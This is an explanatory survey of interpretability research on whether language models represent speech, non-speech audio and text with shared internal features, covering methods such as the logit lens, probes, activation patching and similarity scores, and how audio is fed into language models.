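# Speech and audio between languages and images: where shared features hold in language models

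## What shared features are, and why speech is a test case

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Many current models also take in speech, music, street noise and pictures. The network turns any input into vectors (long lists of numbers) and passes them through a stack of layers before it produces an answer. Researchers can extract and compare these vectors. When a model processes the same sentence in English and in Chinese, the vectors in its middle layers are more similar than those for two unrelated sentences. A common explanation is that the model maps both languages onto shared features, which are internal directions or units that represent a concept regardless of the form it arrives in.

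That explanation, the shared-feature account, has good support for written languages. Researchers dispute whether it extends to other modalities (forms of input, which include text, speech, other sound and images), and much of the argument has concerned images. Sound deserves separate attention because it includes both speech, which can be written down word for word, and sounds such as a dog's bark, which can only be described. Many models receive both through the same components, so researchers can ask how much feature sharing depends on the presence of words.

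### Hidden states and features

Nearly all of these models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words. One version of Meta's Llama needs four tokens for "Colosseum", according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for showing non-experts the inside of a model. Each token becomes a vector, and each layer then updates every vector in two steps. An attention step brings in information from earlier positions in the sequence, and then a small feed-forward network transforms the result. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, an output layer scores every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses those scores to choose the next token.

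When a language model is given the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", the hidden state at the final position starts as little more than the vector for "of". As it passes through the layers, it takes in information from the earlier words, and the output layer then ranks "Rome" first. Separate networks convert sound and images into vectors, which occupy positions in the sequence next to the text tokens. The same layers then process all of these vectors, so a hidden state from a recording has the same number of dimensions as one from a sentence, and researchers can compare them directly.

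Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, define a feature as any subspace of the space of hidden states, and treat its meaning as something to establish by experiment. Most work on shared features uses the term more narrowly, to mean a single direction in that space. The further a hidden state extends along the "train" direction, the more strongly the model represents trains at that point. The direction counts as shared if this holds for the English word, the French word and, perhaps, the noise of a locomotive.

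Two hidden states may share the "train" direction but differ in many other ways, including in a direction that marks the language or modality. An overall similarity score averages over all of these, so even a high score doesn't identify a shared feature, and there can still be one when the score is middling.

### The semantic hub hypothesis

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) gave the shared-feature account an explicit, testable form. The name comes from a neuroscience theory in which a "hub" in the brain's anterior temporal lobe integrates meaning from "spokes" for sight, hearing and so on. In the version for language models, early layers map every kind of input into a common space, middle layers compute in that space, and late layers convert the result into the form the output requires. The alternative is a model that processes each kind of input in its own region.

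The test needs an English sentence *a*, its Chinese translation *b*, and an unrelated Chinese sentence *c*. Write M(*x*) for the model's hidden state for *x*, and sim for a similarity measure. Wu and colleagues use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. The hypothesis predicts that

sim(M(*a*), M(*b*)) > sim(M(*a*), M(*c*)).

The test requires matching inputs to be more similar than non-matching ones. It is relative because raw similarities between vectors with thousands of dimensions are hard to interpret. Since *b* and *c* are both Chinese, whatever marks a hidden state as Chinese is present on both sides of the inequality and roughly cancels out, so a model can pass even if its hidden states for different languages are far apart.

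Wu and colleagues ran the test on 5,260 professionally translated English-Chinese sentence pairs with four models. Llama-2 and Llama-3 were trained mostly on English, Baichuan-2 mainly on Chinese, and BLOOM on a more balanced mixture. They compared the hidden states at the last token of each sentence, after adding a short fixed phrase ("This represents" or its Chinese equivalent), and subtracted the average similarity of non-matching pairs from the similarity of translations. Translations were more similar than non-matching pairs in all four models, most clearly in the middle layers.

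Wu and colleagues also tested which language the common space resembles. They fed 1,000 openings of Chinese Wikipedia text to Llama-3 and checked, at every layer, whether the hidden state was closer to the next Chinese token or to its English translation. Neither was detectable above chance in the early layers. From about layer 17 to layer 31 the state was much closer to the English token, and it became closer to the Chinese one only at the very end. Baichuan-2 showed the reverse, with English text passing through states closer to Chinese. BLOOM had no clear intermediate language, and the tokens nearest to its middle states were often symbols without evident meaning. BLOOM had still passed the similarity test, so a common space does not have to resemble any one language.

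To test whether the common space affects what a model writes, Wu and colleagues took the difference between the hidden states for "Good" and "Bad" and added it to the hidden states of models that were continuing Spanish or Chinese texts. English steering words shifted the sentiment about as well as words in the text's own language, and in one case they did better. Llama-2's continuations of Spanish texts had a mean sentiment score of 0.144 without steering. Steering towards the negative with Spanish words left the score at 0.143, while steering with English words lowered it to 0.097.

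A later study looked at individual features instead of whole hidden states. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained their own models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% (an equal share) and 90% of the data. They broke the models' computations down into thousands of features and gave each a multilingual score, an entropy that is near 0 if the feature is active in only one language and near 1 if it is equally active in all five. In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the output. A model trained without English produced the same curve, peaking at layers 5 and 6. This fits BLOOM's result and suggests that languages can share features without the model "thinking in English". The models were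 small (about 178 million parameters), but the pattern also appeared in the larger Llama 3.2 1B. It was absent from models with only four layers.

### Translations, captions and one noisy clip

Translations are an easy case for shared features. Two translations of a sentence have nearly the same content, both are sequences of similar units, and the model learned to predict both in the same way. An image and its caption are much less alike. "A man waiting on a platform" leaves out the man's coat, the weather, the colour of the sign and the position of everything in the frame, and the model receives the image as a grid of patches with no obvious counterpart to word order. Wu and colleagues state that an image and its caption are not exact semantic equivalents. If their hidden states are less similar than those of two translations, it is therefore hard to tell whether the model stores images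 separately or the caption just leaves out most of the image.

Even between languages, sharing depends on what the inputs have in common. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) located the attention heads (the parallel units of the attention step) that make a verb agree with its subject in 29 languages. The heads were similar across languages that change the verb to match the subject, and less similar for languages that don't, such as Chinese. English fell in between. Its one inflected case, the third-person "-s", matched the common pattern better than its other verb forms did. Sharing thus followed the grammatical operation, and it would be reasonable to expect the same of sound, with more sharing where a recording and a text call for the same processing.

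Sound needs to be divided up before we can ask which of the two cases it resembles. In a short clip, for example, an angry passenger might say "the train is late" as a train goes by.

A transcript keeps only the words of speech. In one respect, those spoken words match their text more closely than translations match each other, because the words, their order and the language are the same.

Paralinguistic information is what the voice conveys beyond the words, such as anger, the speaker's identity and accent, and which word is stressed. A transcript leaves all of this out. A writer could add "she said angrily", but that only describes the voice, much as a caption describes a picture.

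The rumble of the train is non-speech audio, as are animal calls, music, and the sounds of machines and weather. The label "train passing" identifies the noise but doesn't specify the train's speed, distance or type.

The clip contains trains twice, once as a word and once as a noise. If the shared-feature account held for all sound, the same "train" feature should respond to both. Unlike in written language, the word, the anger and the rumble can all fall within the same fraction of a second, so a single position in the model's input may have to carry all three. How much of each the model preserves depends partly on its training. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists speech recognition, speaker verification and emotion recognition among the tasks that speech models support. These tasks reward preserving different information,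 and training on transcription alone does not reward a network for preserving the anger.

### The methods and what they can show

Similarity scores measure how alike two sets of hidden states are overall. Most of the more detailed evidence on speech and sound comes from four other methods.

The **logit lens** applies the model's output layer to a hidden state from the middle of the network, to see which word that state is closest to. It requires no training, and Wu and colleagues used it to compare English and Chinese tokens. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the hidden state at "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower gives "France" first and "Paris" third at layer 20. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the method assumes middle layers use the same format as the last one. Later layers may overwrite a word that ranks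 high at layer 10, and the model may rely on information that never shows up as a top-ranked word. Unreadable output is even weaker evidence about what a state represents. *LatentLens* (2026) reports an image position at which the logit lens gave "potato", a plausible continuation of "couch", while a method that searched for the nearest text representations gave "couch" itself.

A **probe** is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from hidden states. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, trained one on each layer of Llama 3.2 1B to tell some 200 languages apart, with 5,000 sentences per language. The F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.91 at the first layer and never fell below 0.88. So the middle layers share content across languages while still encoding which language the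 text is in, which is compatible with the hub test for the reason given above. The result comes from a single small model, but it suggests that a recording could share features with its transcript and still be clearly identifiable as a recording. A probe cannot establish whether the model uses the property it detects. For example, a probe may recover anger from a hidden state even if the model doesn't use that information when it answers.

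A **sparse autoencoder** rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. For Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model with 34 layers, Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, used dictionaries of about 262,000 features, with only 100 to 150 active at a time. The inputs that activate a feature suggest what it represents, so a feature that responds to both the written and the spoken word "train" would be a candidate for sharing. Researchers can also subtract selected features from the hidden state and observe the effect, as *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) describes. But Joshi and colleagues stress that the dictionary is not guaranteed to be unique, and the reconstruction is never perfect. On a 0-to-1 scale of fidelity, Qian and Scherrer measured 0.90 to 0.96 for the Gemma dictionaries but only 0.26 to 0.55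 for a set made for Llama. Even the Gemma features missed something important. Copying whole hidden states could switch the output to English in 76 to 97% of cases, but adding and removing the features that seemed to represent the languages left the rate at its starting level of 0 to 5%.

**Activation patching** tests whether particular activations inside a model affect its output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines it as overwriting some of a model's activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. If copying a hidden state from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in" changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", that state was enough to cause the change.

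Qian and Scherrer applied patching across languages, using reading-comprehension questions that Gemma answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another. They copied the hidden state at the last position from the successful run into the failing one. Accuracy was 0.22 when they patched layer 16 and 0.71 when they patched layer 17. Hidden states from a different question raised it only to 0.26, about chance with four options, so the improvement came from the content of the question rather than a general signal of competence. In their translation experiments, a default towards English became available first, the content one layer later, and the choice of a specific non-English target language around layer 24. Two other models went through the same stages at different depths. This is strong evidence for content that can move between languages, but Qian and Scherrer note that they patched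 only one position at one layer at a time, so where a patch had no effect, the information may have been at other positions.

### What each comparison predicts

"Like another language" and "like an image" are vague phrases unless they imply different observations. The table gives an interpretation of each that the evidence on sound can support or contradict.

| | If a model treats the sound like another language | If a model treats the sound like an image |
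|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Recording and text match about as closely as two translations, most of all in the middle layers. | Matching pairs still beat non-matching ones, but by less, and the two modalities stay further apart. |
| Readability as words | Middle layers yield the content word by word, in order, much as Chinese text yields English words. | Some positions yield names of objects or qualities. There is no running text, and much of the content has no word. |
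| Shared units | Many of the neurons and features that respond to the written form also respond to the sound, and changing them affects both. | Most units respond to one modality. The shared ones stand for broad concepts. |
| Use in answering | Hidden states from the recording can stand in for those from text, and the model answers spoken and written questions about equally well. | The information is decodable but has less influence on the answer, and accuracy falls behind text. |

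The entries in the right-hand column are deliberately weaker versions of those on the left. Wu and colleagues found that images and audio clips also pass the basic test of matching against non-matching pairs, so a pass cannot decide between the columns. The size of the margin might, if the comparison with translations is fair. Readability is also a matter of degree. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) applied the logit lens to the positions that a photographed plate occupied in a vision-language model, and from the middle layers on, the lens produced "plate", "white" and "round". For a hat and a bowl, the object's name was the top result from the earliest layers. These words are accurate but don't form a transcript. If a recording of "the train is late" yielded "train" and "late" at scattered positions, the result would be more like that for the plate than that for a Chinese sentence.

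A model may fit different columns for different sounds. The passenger's words could behave like a second language while the rumble behaves like a picture of a train. The anger may fit neither column well, because it has no transcript and no object to name. A single sound can also match different columns in different rows. For example, spoken words might closely resemble their written form but still have less effect on the answer.

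## How sound enters a language model

Before a text-trained language model can process the passenger's "the train is late", the system has to convert the recording into vectors of the size the model accepts. Most current systems do this in one of two ways. In the adapter design, an audio encoder (a separate neural network) turns the sound into continuous vectors, and a small adapter converts them into a form the text-trained model, called the backbone, can process. In the discrete-unit design, the system turns the sound into a sequence of numbered codes and adds those codes to the backbone's vocabulary.

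Developers train both designs in several ways, some of which directly reward the model for making speech resemble text. Similarity that results from such a reward is weaker evidence for the shared-feature account than similarity that appears without one.

### The adapter design

Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni, which takes text, images, sound and video, uses the adapter design. According to the *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025), the system samples a recording 16,000 times a second and computes a mel spectrogram, a table of the energy in 128 frequency bands. Each column covers 25 milliseconds, and a new one starts every 10 milliseconds, so if the passenger's sentence lasts one second, it becomes about 100 columns.

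The columns go into an encoder that started out as Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. Whisper's first layers halve the number of columns, leaving 50 vectors, or frames, which pass through 32 transformer layers. Averaging each pair of neighbouring frames then leaves 25. *Stride-k Subsampling* (2026) describes this step for Qwen2-Audio, the earlier model whose encoder Qwen2.5-Omni uses. The adapter projects the 25 frames to the backbone's vector size, and they occupy 25 audio positions next to the prompt's text.

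Each position nominally covers 40 milliseconds, a fraction of a word. But the encoder's attention has mixed information within two-second blocks, so a vector from the middle of "train" may carry information about the whole word and its neighbours.

Training starts with the backbone frozen. The Qwen developers first trained the adapter and then the encoder on recordings paired with text, before unfreezing everything for a second stage that included 300 billion tokens of audio data. The pairs typically come from two tasks, transcription and captioning. *SALMONN* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2023), an early model for speech, music and other sounds, used transcription for speech and captioning for the rest. A model trained this way learns to map a passenger's sentence to its exact words and the rumble of a train to a description such as "a train passes". SALMONN was then trained on about 4,400 hours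 of instruction data, with tasks such as translation, emotion recognition and question answering.

After instruction tuning, SALMONN sometimes performed a familiar task, such as transcription, instead of following its instructions. When Tang and colleagues scaled down the small set of weights they had added to the backbone, the model could answer questions and tell stories about audio, but it did worse on the tasks it had been trained on.

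*Voxtral* (Liu, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2025) compares two training patterns for Mistral's speech models. In the first, the model transcribes a stretch of speech. In the second, it produces the text of what is said next in the recording. Training on transcripts alone gave good transcription but almost no correct answers to spoken questions. Training on continuations alone gave good answers, but the word error rate (wrong, missing and added words as a share of the true transcript) was nearly 60%. An even mixture came close to the better result on both tasks. Turning speech into words and using those words may be separate abilities, or a model trained only to transcribe may simply transcribe the question instead of answering it.

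### The discrete-unit design

*Scaling Analysis of Interleaved Speech-Text Language Models* (Maimon, Hassid and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to turn speech into discrete units. This method starts with HuBERT, an encoder that learns from recordings without transcripts by filling in masked stretches of speech. A clustering algorithm sorts HuBERT's output vectors into a fixed number of groups, and each vector is replaced with the number of its group. The spoken sentence "The train is late" becomes a string of numbers, and each number has its own entry in the table that also holds the vector for the written token "train". These new entries start with no connection to text, so any relation between the spoken and the written word has to develop in training.

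Units of this kind mostly capture speech sounds and carry little information about the speaker. Codecs, which are compression networks, instead produce units designed for rebuilding the waveform. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a model that uses a codec with 4,096 possible codes and emits one for every 600 samples, or 40 a second. The codec turns both speech and other sounds such as rumble into a single sequence, which the backbone handles like text.

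Several recent models combine the two designs:

- *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) describes training that began with discrete tokens and added continuous encoders later.
- The *LongCat-Flash-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes early training on four parallel codes per frame, one for meaning and three for acoustic detail. The model also has a continuous encoder for audio input.
- The model in *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026) receives all sound through one continuous encoder, but it produces speech from a vocabulary of 65,536 codes and other sounds from a separate one of 8,192.

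With discrete units, speech training can use the same next-token prediction that produced the text model. In the simplest version, the model sees only speech and predicts each unit from the ones before it. Interleaving mixes speech and text within a sentence, so the model might receive "the train" as text and "is late" as speech units, followed by more text. Maimon and colleagues selected spoken stretches of random length, averaging ten words, until speech made up 30% of the words. They varied which words were spoken between passes through the data.

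One study trained models from the same small text model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with and without interleaving speech and text, and tested them on speech alone. The interleaved model did better on tests of meaning after as little as 5,000 training steps, or about 720 million tokens, and its lead appeared to grow with further training. Starting from a text model also worked better than starting from random weights. With a weaker text model, OPT-125M, interleaving could take much longer to help. The results suggest that knowledge from text transfers to speech even when transcription is not a training task, as would be expected if speech and text share features. But the tests measure only behaviour, so they cannot show where in the model the transfer happens or how much of it depends on interleaving rather than text pretraining, which *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026) examines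 by ablation.

### Where training pushes speech towards text

Transcription directly trains the adapter to connect speech with text, because the target for each recording is the words spoken in it. While the backbone is frozen, the adapter can succeed only by producing vectors that the existing text layers turn into those words.

Distillation is also a direct method, although it acts on the model's answers. According to the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), the model still answered spoken questions clearly worse than written ones after the first stage of fine-tuning. Its developers therefore had it answer the written version of each question and used that answer as the training target for the spoken version. If the model later processes the two versions alike, that is partly because of this training.

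Interleaving and Voxtral's continuation pattern encourage shared features for speech and text less directly than transcription does. They train the model to use speech to predict later text, but never give it a spoken word with the written form as the target. Training on speech units alone does not itself encourage shared features. If the middle layers of an interleaved model with HuBERT units represented spoken and written "train" alike, that would therefore be stronger evidence than the same result in Qwen2.5-Omni, whose encoder had learned from transcripts before it was connected to the backbone.

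### The length mismatch

Speech takes up far more positions than the same words in writing. In *Which Speech Representation Better Matches Text-Native Reasoning?*, Ye, Tan and colleagues (2026) tokenized the transcripts of 960 hours of English audiobooks and found an average of 3.32 text tokens per second of speech. The table compares other rates with that figure.

| Stage or model | Vectors or tokens per second | For each text token |
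|---|---|---|
| Spectrogram columns | 100 | 30 |
| Whisper encoder frames | 50 | 15 |
| Apertus 1.5 audio codes | 40 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni audio positions | 25 | 7.5 |
| Voxtral audio positions | 12.5 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni audio positions | 6.25 | 1.9 |
| Text tokens | 3.32 | 1 |
| SALMONN audio positions | 2.9 | 0.9 |

In Qwen2.5-Omni, the passenger's four words are spread over 25 positions, none of which obviously corresponds to the text token "train". To compare the speech with the text, a researcher has to average over positions, pick one, or align them by time, and the choice can affect the measured similarity.

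Liu and colleagues tested Voxtral at four rates of audio vectors per second. Lowering the rate from 50 to 12.5 barely affected transcription and raised accuracy on spoken questions by 1.5 points. At 6.25, the error rate for French rose by more than a point. They suggest that at 12.5 each audio vector carries about as much information as a text token, although by Ye and colleagues' count there are still almost four audio vectors for every text token.

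Images also take up many positions, but they differ from text in another way, because their positions form a grid. Qwen2.5-Omni cuts a picture into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and merges each block of four, so a picture of 448 by 448 pixels fills 256 positions. The model numbers these positions by row and column and gives them all the same time value. It numbers audio positions in a single sequence, as it does text tokens, so spoken words arrive in the same order as written ones, unlike the contents of a picture.

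In other respects sound is closer to images. The number of positions depends on the length of the clip, as it does on the size of a picture, so a second of silence takes up as many positions as a second of speech. The rumble unfolds over time but contains no words. Tang and colleagues note that earlier systems often treated such sounds as fixed-size spectrogram images and processed them with vision methods, which left those systems unable to handle speech. SALMONN's adapter is a modified vision component that processes each third of a second as if it were an image.

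### Frame rate and depth of alignment

A June 2026 study by Ye and colleagues tested whether the mismatch itself makes spoken questions harder. They kept the Whisper encoder and the backbone, Qwen3-4B, frozen and trained only the parts between and after them, about 100 million parameters. They converted speech into discrete tokens at eight rates, from 50 a second down to 2.08. The lower rates would have done badly just for lack of capacity if every token held the same number of bits, so they fixed the total at 600 bits per second, which gives 12 bits per token at the fastest rate and 288 at the slowest.

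The best token rate depended on the task. Transcription worked best between 4.17 and 12.5 tokens a second. Producing speech from text got steadily worse as the rate fell, and dropped sharply near the text rate. For spoken questions with spoken answers, scores peaked at 4.17 and 6.25 tokens a second and differed by up to a factor of four across the range.

Ye and colleagues stretched and compressed the backbone's text input by interpolating between token vectors to explain why the optimum lies a little above 3.32. Accuracy on a written exam stayed above 50% when the input was 0.8 to 2.2 times its normal length, but dropped sharply below 0.8. If the speech rate equaled the average text rate, the speech input for many sentences would be shorter than their transcripts.

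This is good evidence that length alone can impair a frozen text model, but the exact optimum may not carry over. The question-answering test required spoken answers, so part of the penalty at low rates comes from producing speech. SALMONN, which uses continuous vectors and a partly trained backbone, runs below the text rate, yet its error rate on clean read speech is only 2.1% (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *SALMONN-2*).

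In a second experiment, Ye and colleagues kept the rate at 4.17 and added a reward for similarity between speech and its transcript. They averaged the hidden states at one layer for a spoken sentence and for its transcript, then trained the speech components so that each recording was closer to its own transcript than to the other transcripts in the batch. This training target closely resembles the semantic hub test. The table gives scores on one set of spoken questions.

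| Layer where training aligned speech with text | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.3 | |
| Input embedding | 21.7 | -1.6 |
| A quarter of the way up | 25.0 | +1.7 |
| Halfway | 30.7 | +7.4 |
| Three quarters of the way up | 27.7 | +4.4 |

The largest gain came at the depth where Wu and colleagues had found translations most alike. Because the backbone was frozen, the improvement must have come from better input vectors. The unchanged text layers can therefore turn some speech inputs into more text-like middle states, and those states help the model answer. The experiment was not designed to test whether a model would reach them without the reward, and it used only one family of backbones and read English speech.

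### Giving the backbone text

In *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (May 2026), Cui, Li and colleagues avoid the problem by supplying the words as text. They modified Whisper to produce a transcript and, for each token, a vector from halfway up Whisper's decoder. They trained these vectors to retain enough information to reconstruct the spectrogram, including how the words were spoken. Their system, TextPro-SLM, averages the vectors into one and places it before the transcript. For "the train is late", the backbone receives its normal text tokens plus one extra position for the voice.

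Cui and colleagues defined the accuracy gap as the difference between a speech model's score on spoken questions and its original text backbone's score on written ones. Averaged over six benchmarks, the gap was 0.7 points for the 7-billion-parameter version of their model, 3.1 for Qwen2.5-Omni, and 4.3 for a cascade in which the original Whisper transcribes the question and an unmodified text model answers it. On mathematics questions, their model's gap was 5.0 points and Qwen2.5-Omni's was 19.7. With its single voice vector, their model also averaged 64.8% on emotion, gender, age and accent, compared with 58.7% for Qwen2.5-Omni.

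Better input explains only part of the improvement. The gap was 3.6 when the unmodified text model received the modified Whisper's transcripts. Most of the remaining improvement came after Cui and colleagues trained the backbone on the original text model's answers, including some to multiple-choice questions similar to those in the benchmarks. Such training can shrink the gap without bringing speech any closer to text. Another model, Kimi-Audio, scored 14.8 points higher on one spoken benchmark than its text backbone did on the written version.

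TextPro-SLM is a useful limiting case for the shared-feature account. A "train" feature will respond to the passenger's word because the backbone receives that word as text, so a match can't show whether features are shared across modalities. Only the anger still enters as sound. The model has no separate input for the rumble, and its training data contained only speech.

### What the encoder lets through

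A language model can form shared features only from the information its audio encoder passes on. The Whisper encoder was trained on speech recognition and translation. *MiDashengLM* (2025) compares it with an encoder trained on general audio captions, using small classifiers on the output of each. On ESC-50, a collection of short environmental recordings, the general encoder scored 94.3 and Whisper 62.5, but Whisper was better at transcription. Whisper's middle layers do contain some information about non-speech sounds, according to earlier work that *Whisper-AuT* (2026) cites, but most adapters read only the last layer.

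Developers have used three approaches to encode both speech and other sounds. SALMONN pairs Whisper with BEATs, an encoder for non-speech audio. Others train one encoder on both kinds of sound, though often in unequal amounts. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) lists a training mix of 90% transcription and 10% audio understanding. Yang and colleagues used an encoder that learned from speech and general audio without transcripts, with an adapter that reads all 13 of the encoder's layers. In a controlled comparison, their system nearly matched the pairing of Whisper and BEATs at captioning sounds (68.1 against 68.3 for the pair) and made fewer errors in transcribing overlapping speakers.

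A model with a broader encoder does not necessarily use more of the sound. *Where Does the Sound Go?* (2026) compares five encoders inside complete audio language models. Whisper-Small scored highest on average, even for emotion and sound captioning, and the models underused acoustic cues whichever encoder they had. The encoders differed in size and training data, so the ranking is little evidence of why Whisper-Small did best. The results do suggest that some of the loss happens after the encoder.

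Transcription training may also make an encoder's output more text-like. When Ye and colleagues replaced Whisper with encoders trained without transcripts, the score on spoken questions fell from 30.7 to 27.3 with WavLM and 25.7 with HuBERT. They attribute Whisper's advantage to features that are already closer to the meaning of text. In a model built on Whisper, the encoder may therefore be partly responsible for a close match between spoken and written "train". If a "train" feature doesn't respond to the rumble of a train, that may be because the encoder discarded the sound.

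## How close speech comes to text, layer by layer

Ye and colleagues improved a frozen text model's answers to spoken questions by training the speech input with a reward for more text-like states halfway up the network. Other researchers have measured how text-like those states are in models trained without that reward, and their results seem to conflict. Some find that speech and text become more similar with depth, while others find that they grow further apart or separate in late layers. Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers use similarity scores that measure different kinds of difference.

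### Three similarity scores

Suppose a researcher has *N* sentences, each as a recording and as a transcript. At a given layer, *s*ᵢ is the vector for the recording of sentence *i*, and *t*ᵢ is the vector for its transcript. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors:

cos(*s*, *t*) = (*s* · *t*) / (‖*s*‖ ‖*t*‖)

Subtracting a non-matching baseline, as Wu and colleagues did, gives a margin:

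margin = average of cos(*s*ᵢ, *t*ᵢ) − average of cos(*s*ᵢ, *t*ⱼ), where *j* ≠ *i*

SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis) compares whole sets of vectors. It subtracts the average vector from each set and keeps only the main directions of variation, for example enough to cover 90% of the variance. It then searches for one direction among the speech vectors and one among the text vectors along which the *N* sentences are ordered and spaced as similarly as possible. The correlation between them is ρ₁. Further searches find more pairs of directions, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and the score is the average:

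SVCCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₖ) / *k*

SVCCA is useful for comparing separate networks because the speech and text vectors can have different numbers of dimensions. But with a few hundred sentences and many directions to choose from, SVCCA will also find correlations in noise, so its score should be compared with the score for random vectors.

Linear CKA also starts by subtracting the averages. If *S* and *T* are the resulting tables, with one row per sentence, then

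CKA = ‖*S*ᵀ*T*‖² / (‖*S*ᵀ*S*‖ ‖*T*ᵀ*T*‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This is the same as listing how similar every sentence is to every other sentence in speech, making the same list for text, and taking the cosine between the lists. CKA is high if sentences that are neighbours in speech are also neighbours in text.

### A worked example

In the following three-dimensional layer, every speech vector equals its text vector plus the same shift, (0, 0, 10). The shift might only mark the input as audio.

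| Sentence | Text vector | Speech vector | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The train is late | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 10) | 0.10 |
| The soup is cold | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 10) | 0.10 |
| The train is early | (−1, 0, 0) | (−1, 0, 10) | 0.10 |
| The soup is hot | (0, −1, 0) | (0, −1, 10) | 0.10 |

Each matching pair has a cosine of 1/√101, or about 0.10, so the speech is almost at right angles to its text. Non-matching pairs average −0.03, which leaves a margin of only 0.13. CKA subtracts the averages, which removes the shift and makes *S* and *T* identical. All three products in the formula are then the same matrix, with 2, 2 and 0 on its diagonal, so CKA = 8 / (√8 × √8) = 1. SVCCA is also 1.

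One study could therefore report that speech and text are nearly unrelated in this layer, and another that they match perfectly, without either being wrong. A search for the closest text vector would also find the right transcript every time, because the right one scores 0.10 and the wrong ones score 0 or −0.10.

The shift doesn't prevent feature sharing, since the first coordinate separates "late" from "early" in the same way for speech and text. But it could still affect the model's computation, because transformers usually rescale a vector to a standard length before each attention and feed-forward step. In this example, rescaling would shrink the first coordinate of the speech vector to a tenth of its value for text. Cosine is sensitive to this effect, unlike CKA.

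CKA can also miss a more serious difference. If speech vectors were text vectors rotated by a quarter turn, the recording of "The train is late" would land exactly on the text vector for "The soup is cold". CKA would still be 1, because the sentences would keep their relative arrangement, but the wrong recordings would score high on the text model's "late" direction. Speech and text can therefore have high CKA or SVCCA without sharing features, in the sense of shared directions.

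*What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?* (2026) describes an experiment that makes this kind of correction on real recordings, subtracting each language's average speech vector before training and testing probes. Any change in accuracy indicates how much the probes depended on directions that mark the language or the speaker.

### Matching audio positions to words

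All three scores need one speech vector for each text vector, but in Qwen2.5-Omni the passenger's four spoken words fill about 25 positions. The simplest solution is to average the vectors over the whole sentence, once for speech and once for text, and compare the two averages. A long pause or a drawn-out "late" then has more weight in the speech average than in the text average.

Finer comparisons pair positions with words, and three recent studies do this differently:

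- Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Modality Gap*, took the most similar audio position for each text token.
- Mousavi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ALAS*, used Whisper's timestamps. If "train" lasts from 0.2 to 0.5 seconds, every position in that window should match the first token of "train".
- *MOSS-Speech* (2025), a report on a model that answers speech with speech, describes a mixed method. A separate aligner matches stretches of speech to stretches of text, and dynamic time warping then finds the best path through each stretch without going backwards in time.

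Picking the best match inflates the score, because the highest of 25 similarities will be fairly high even by chance. Using timestamps avoids this, but it relies on the model representing a word while the speaker is saying it, and some of the information may only be available afterwards.

Xiang and colleagues did not force their matches between text tokens and audio positions into any order. Later text tokens still usually matched later audio positions, with an average rank correlation of 0.85 at the end of training (1 would be perfect order). Accidental matches would have jumped around the recording, so this ordering is independent evidence that the models had learned a rough word-by-word correspondence. They learned it even though their training data paired spoken questions with written answers and contained no timings.

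### Thirty languages in speech and text

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *How do Multimodal Foundation Models Encode Text and Speech?*, compared languages and modalities within the same models. They used FLEURS, a dataset in which people read the same Wikipedia sentences aloud in many languages, and chose 30 languages that differ in family, script and amount of available training data. Most languages had 250 to 350 sentences after repeated readings were removed. They averaged over positions, computed SVCCA keeping 90% of the variance, and used random vectors as a baseline.

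The three models differ a great deal:

- SeamlessM4T is a translation system with one 24-layer encoder for speech and another for text. Lee and colleagues compared layers at the same depth in the two encoders.
- SONAR turns a whole sentence into a single vector of 1,024 numbers. It has one text encoder for all languages and a separate speech encoder for each language, and its developers explicitly trained it to give a sentence the same vector in any language or modality.
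- SALMONN, described in the previous section, is the only one of the three in which speech and text pass through the same language model.

In all three, similarity between speech and text fell in the first few layers and then generally rose with depth. Lee and colleagues suggest that the early layers are specialised, processing acoustic detail such as the speaker's identity in speech encoders and mostly syntax in text encoders. In SALMONN, similarity levelled off and dropped slightly in later layers, perhaps because the model has to produce text at the end.

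Similarity was lower throughout for languages with less training data. The components that shorten the audio in SeamlessM4T and SALMONN brought speech slightly closer to text for languages with moderate or plentiful data, but had little effect for the rest. SONAR's pooling into a single vector, together with its training objective, reduced the difference between speech and text the most.

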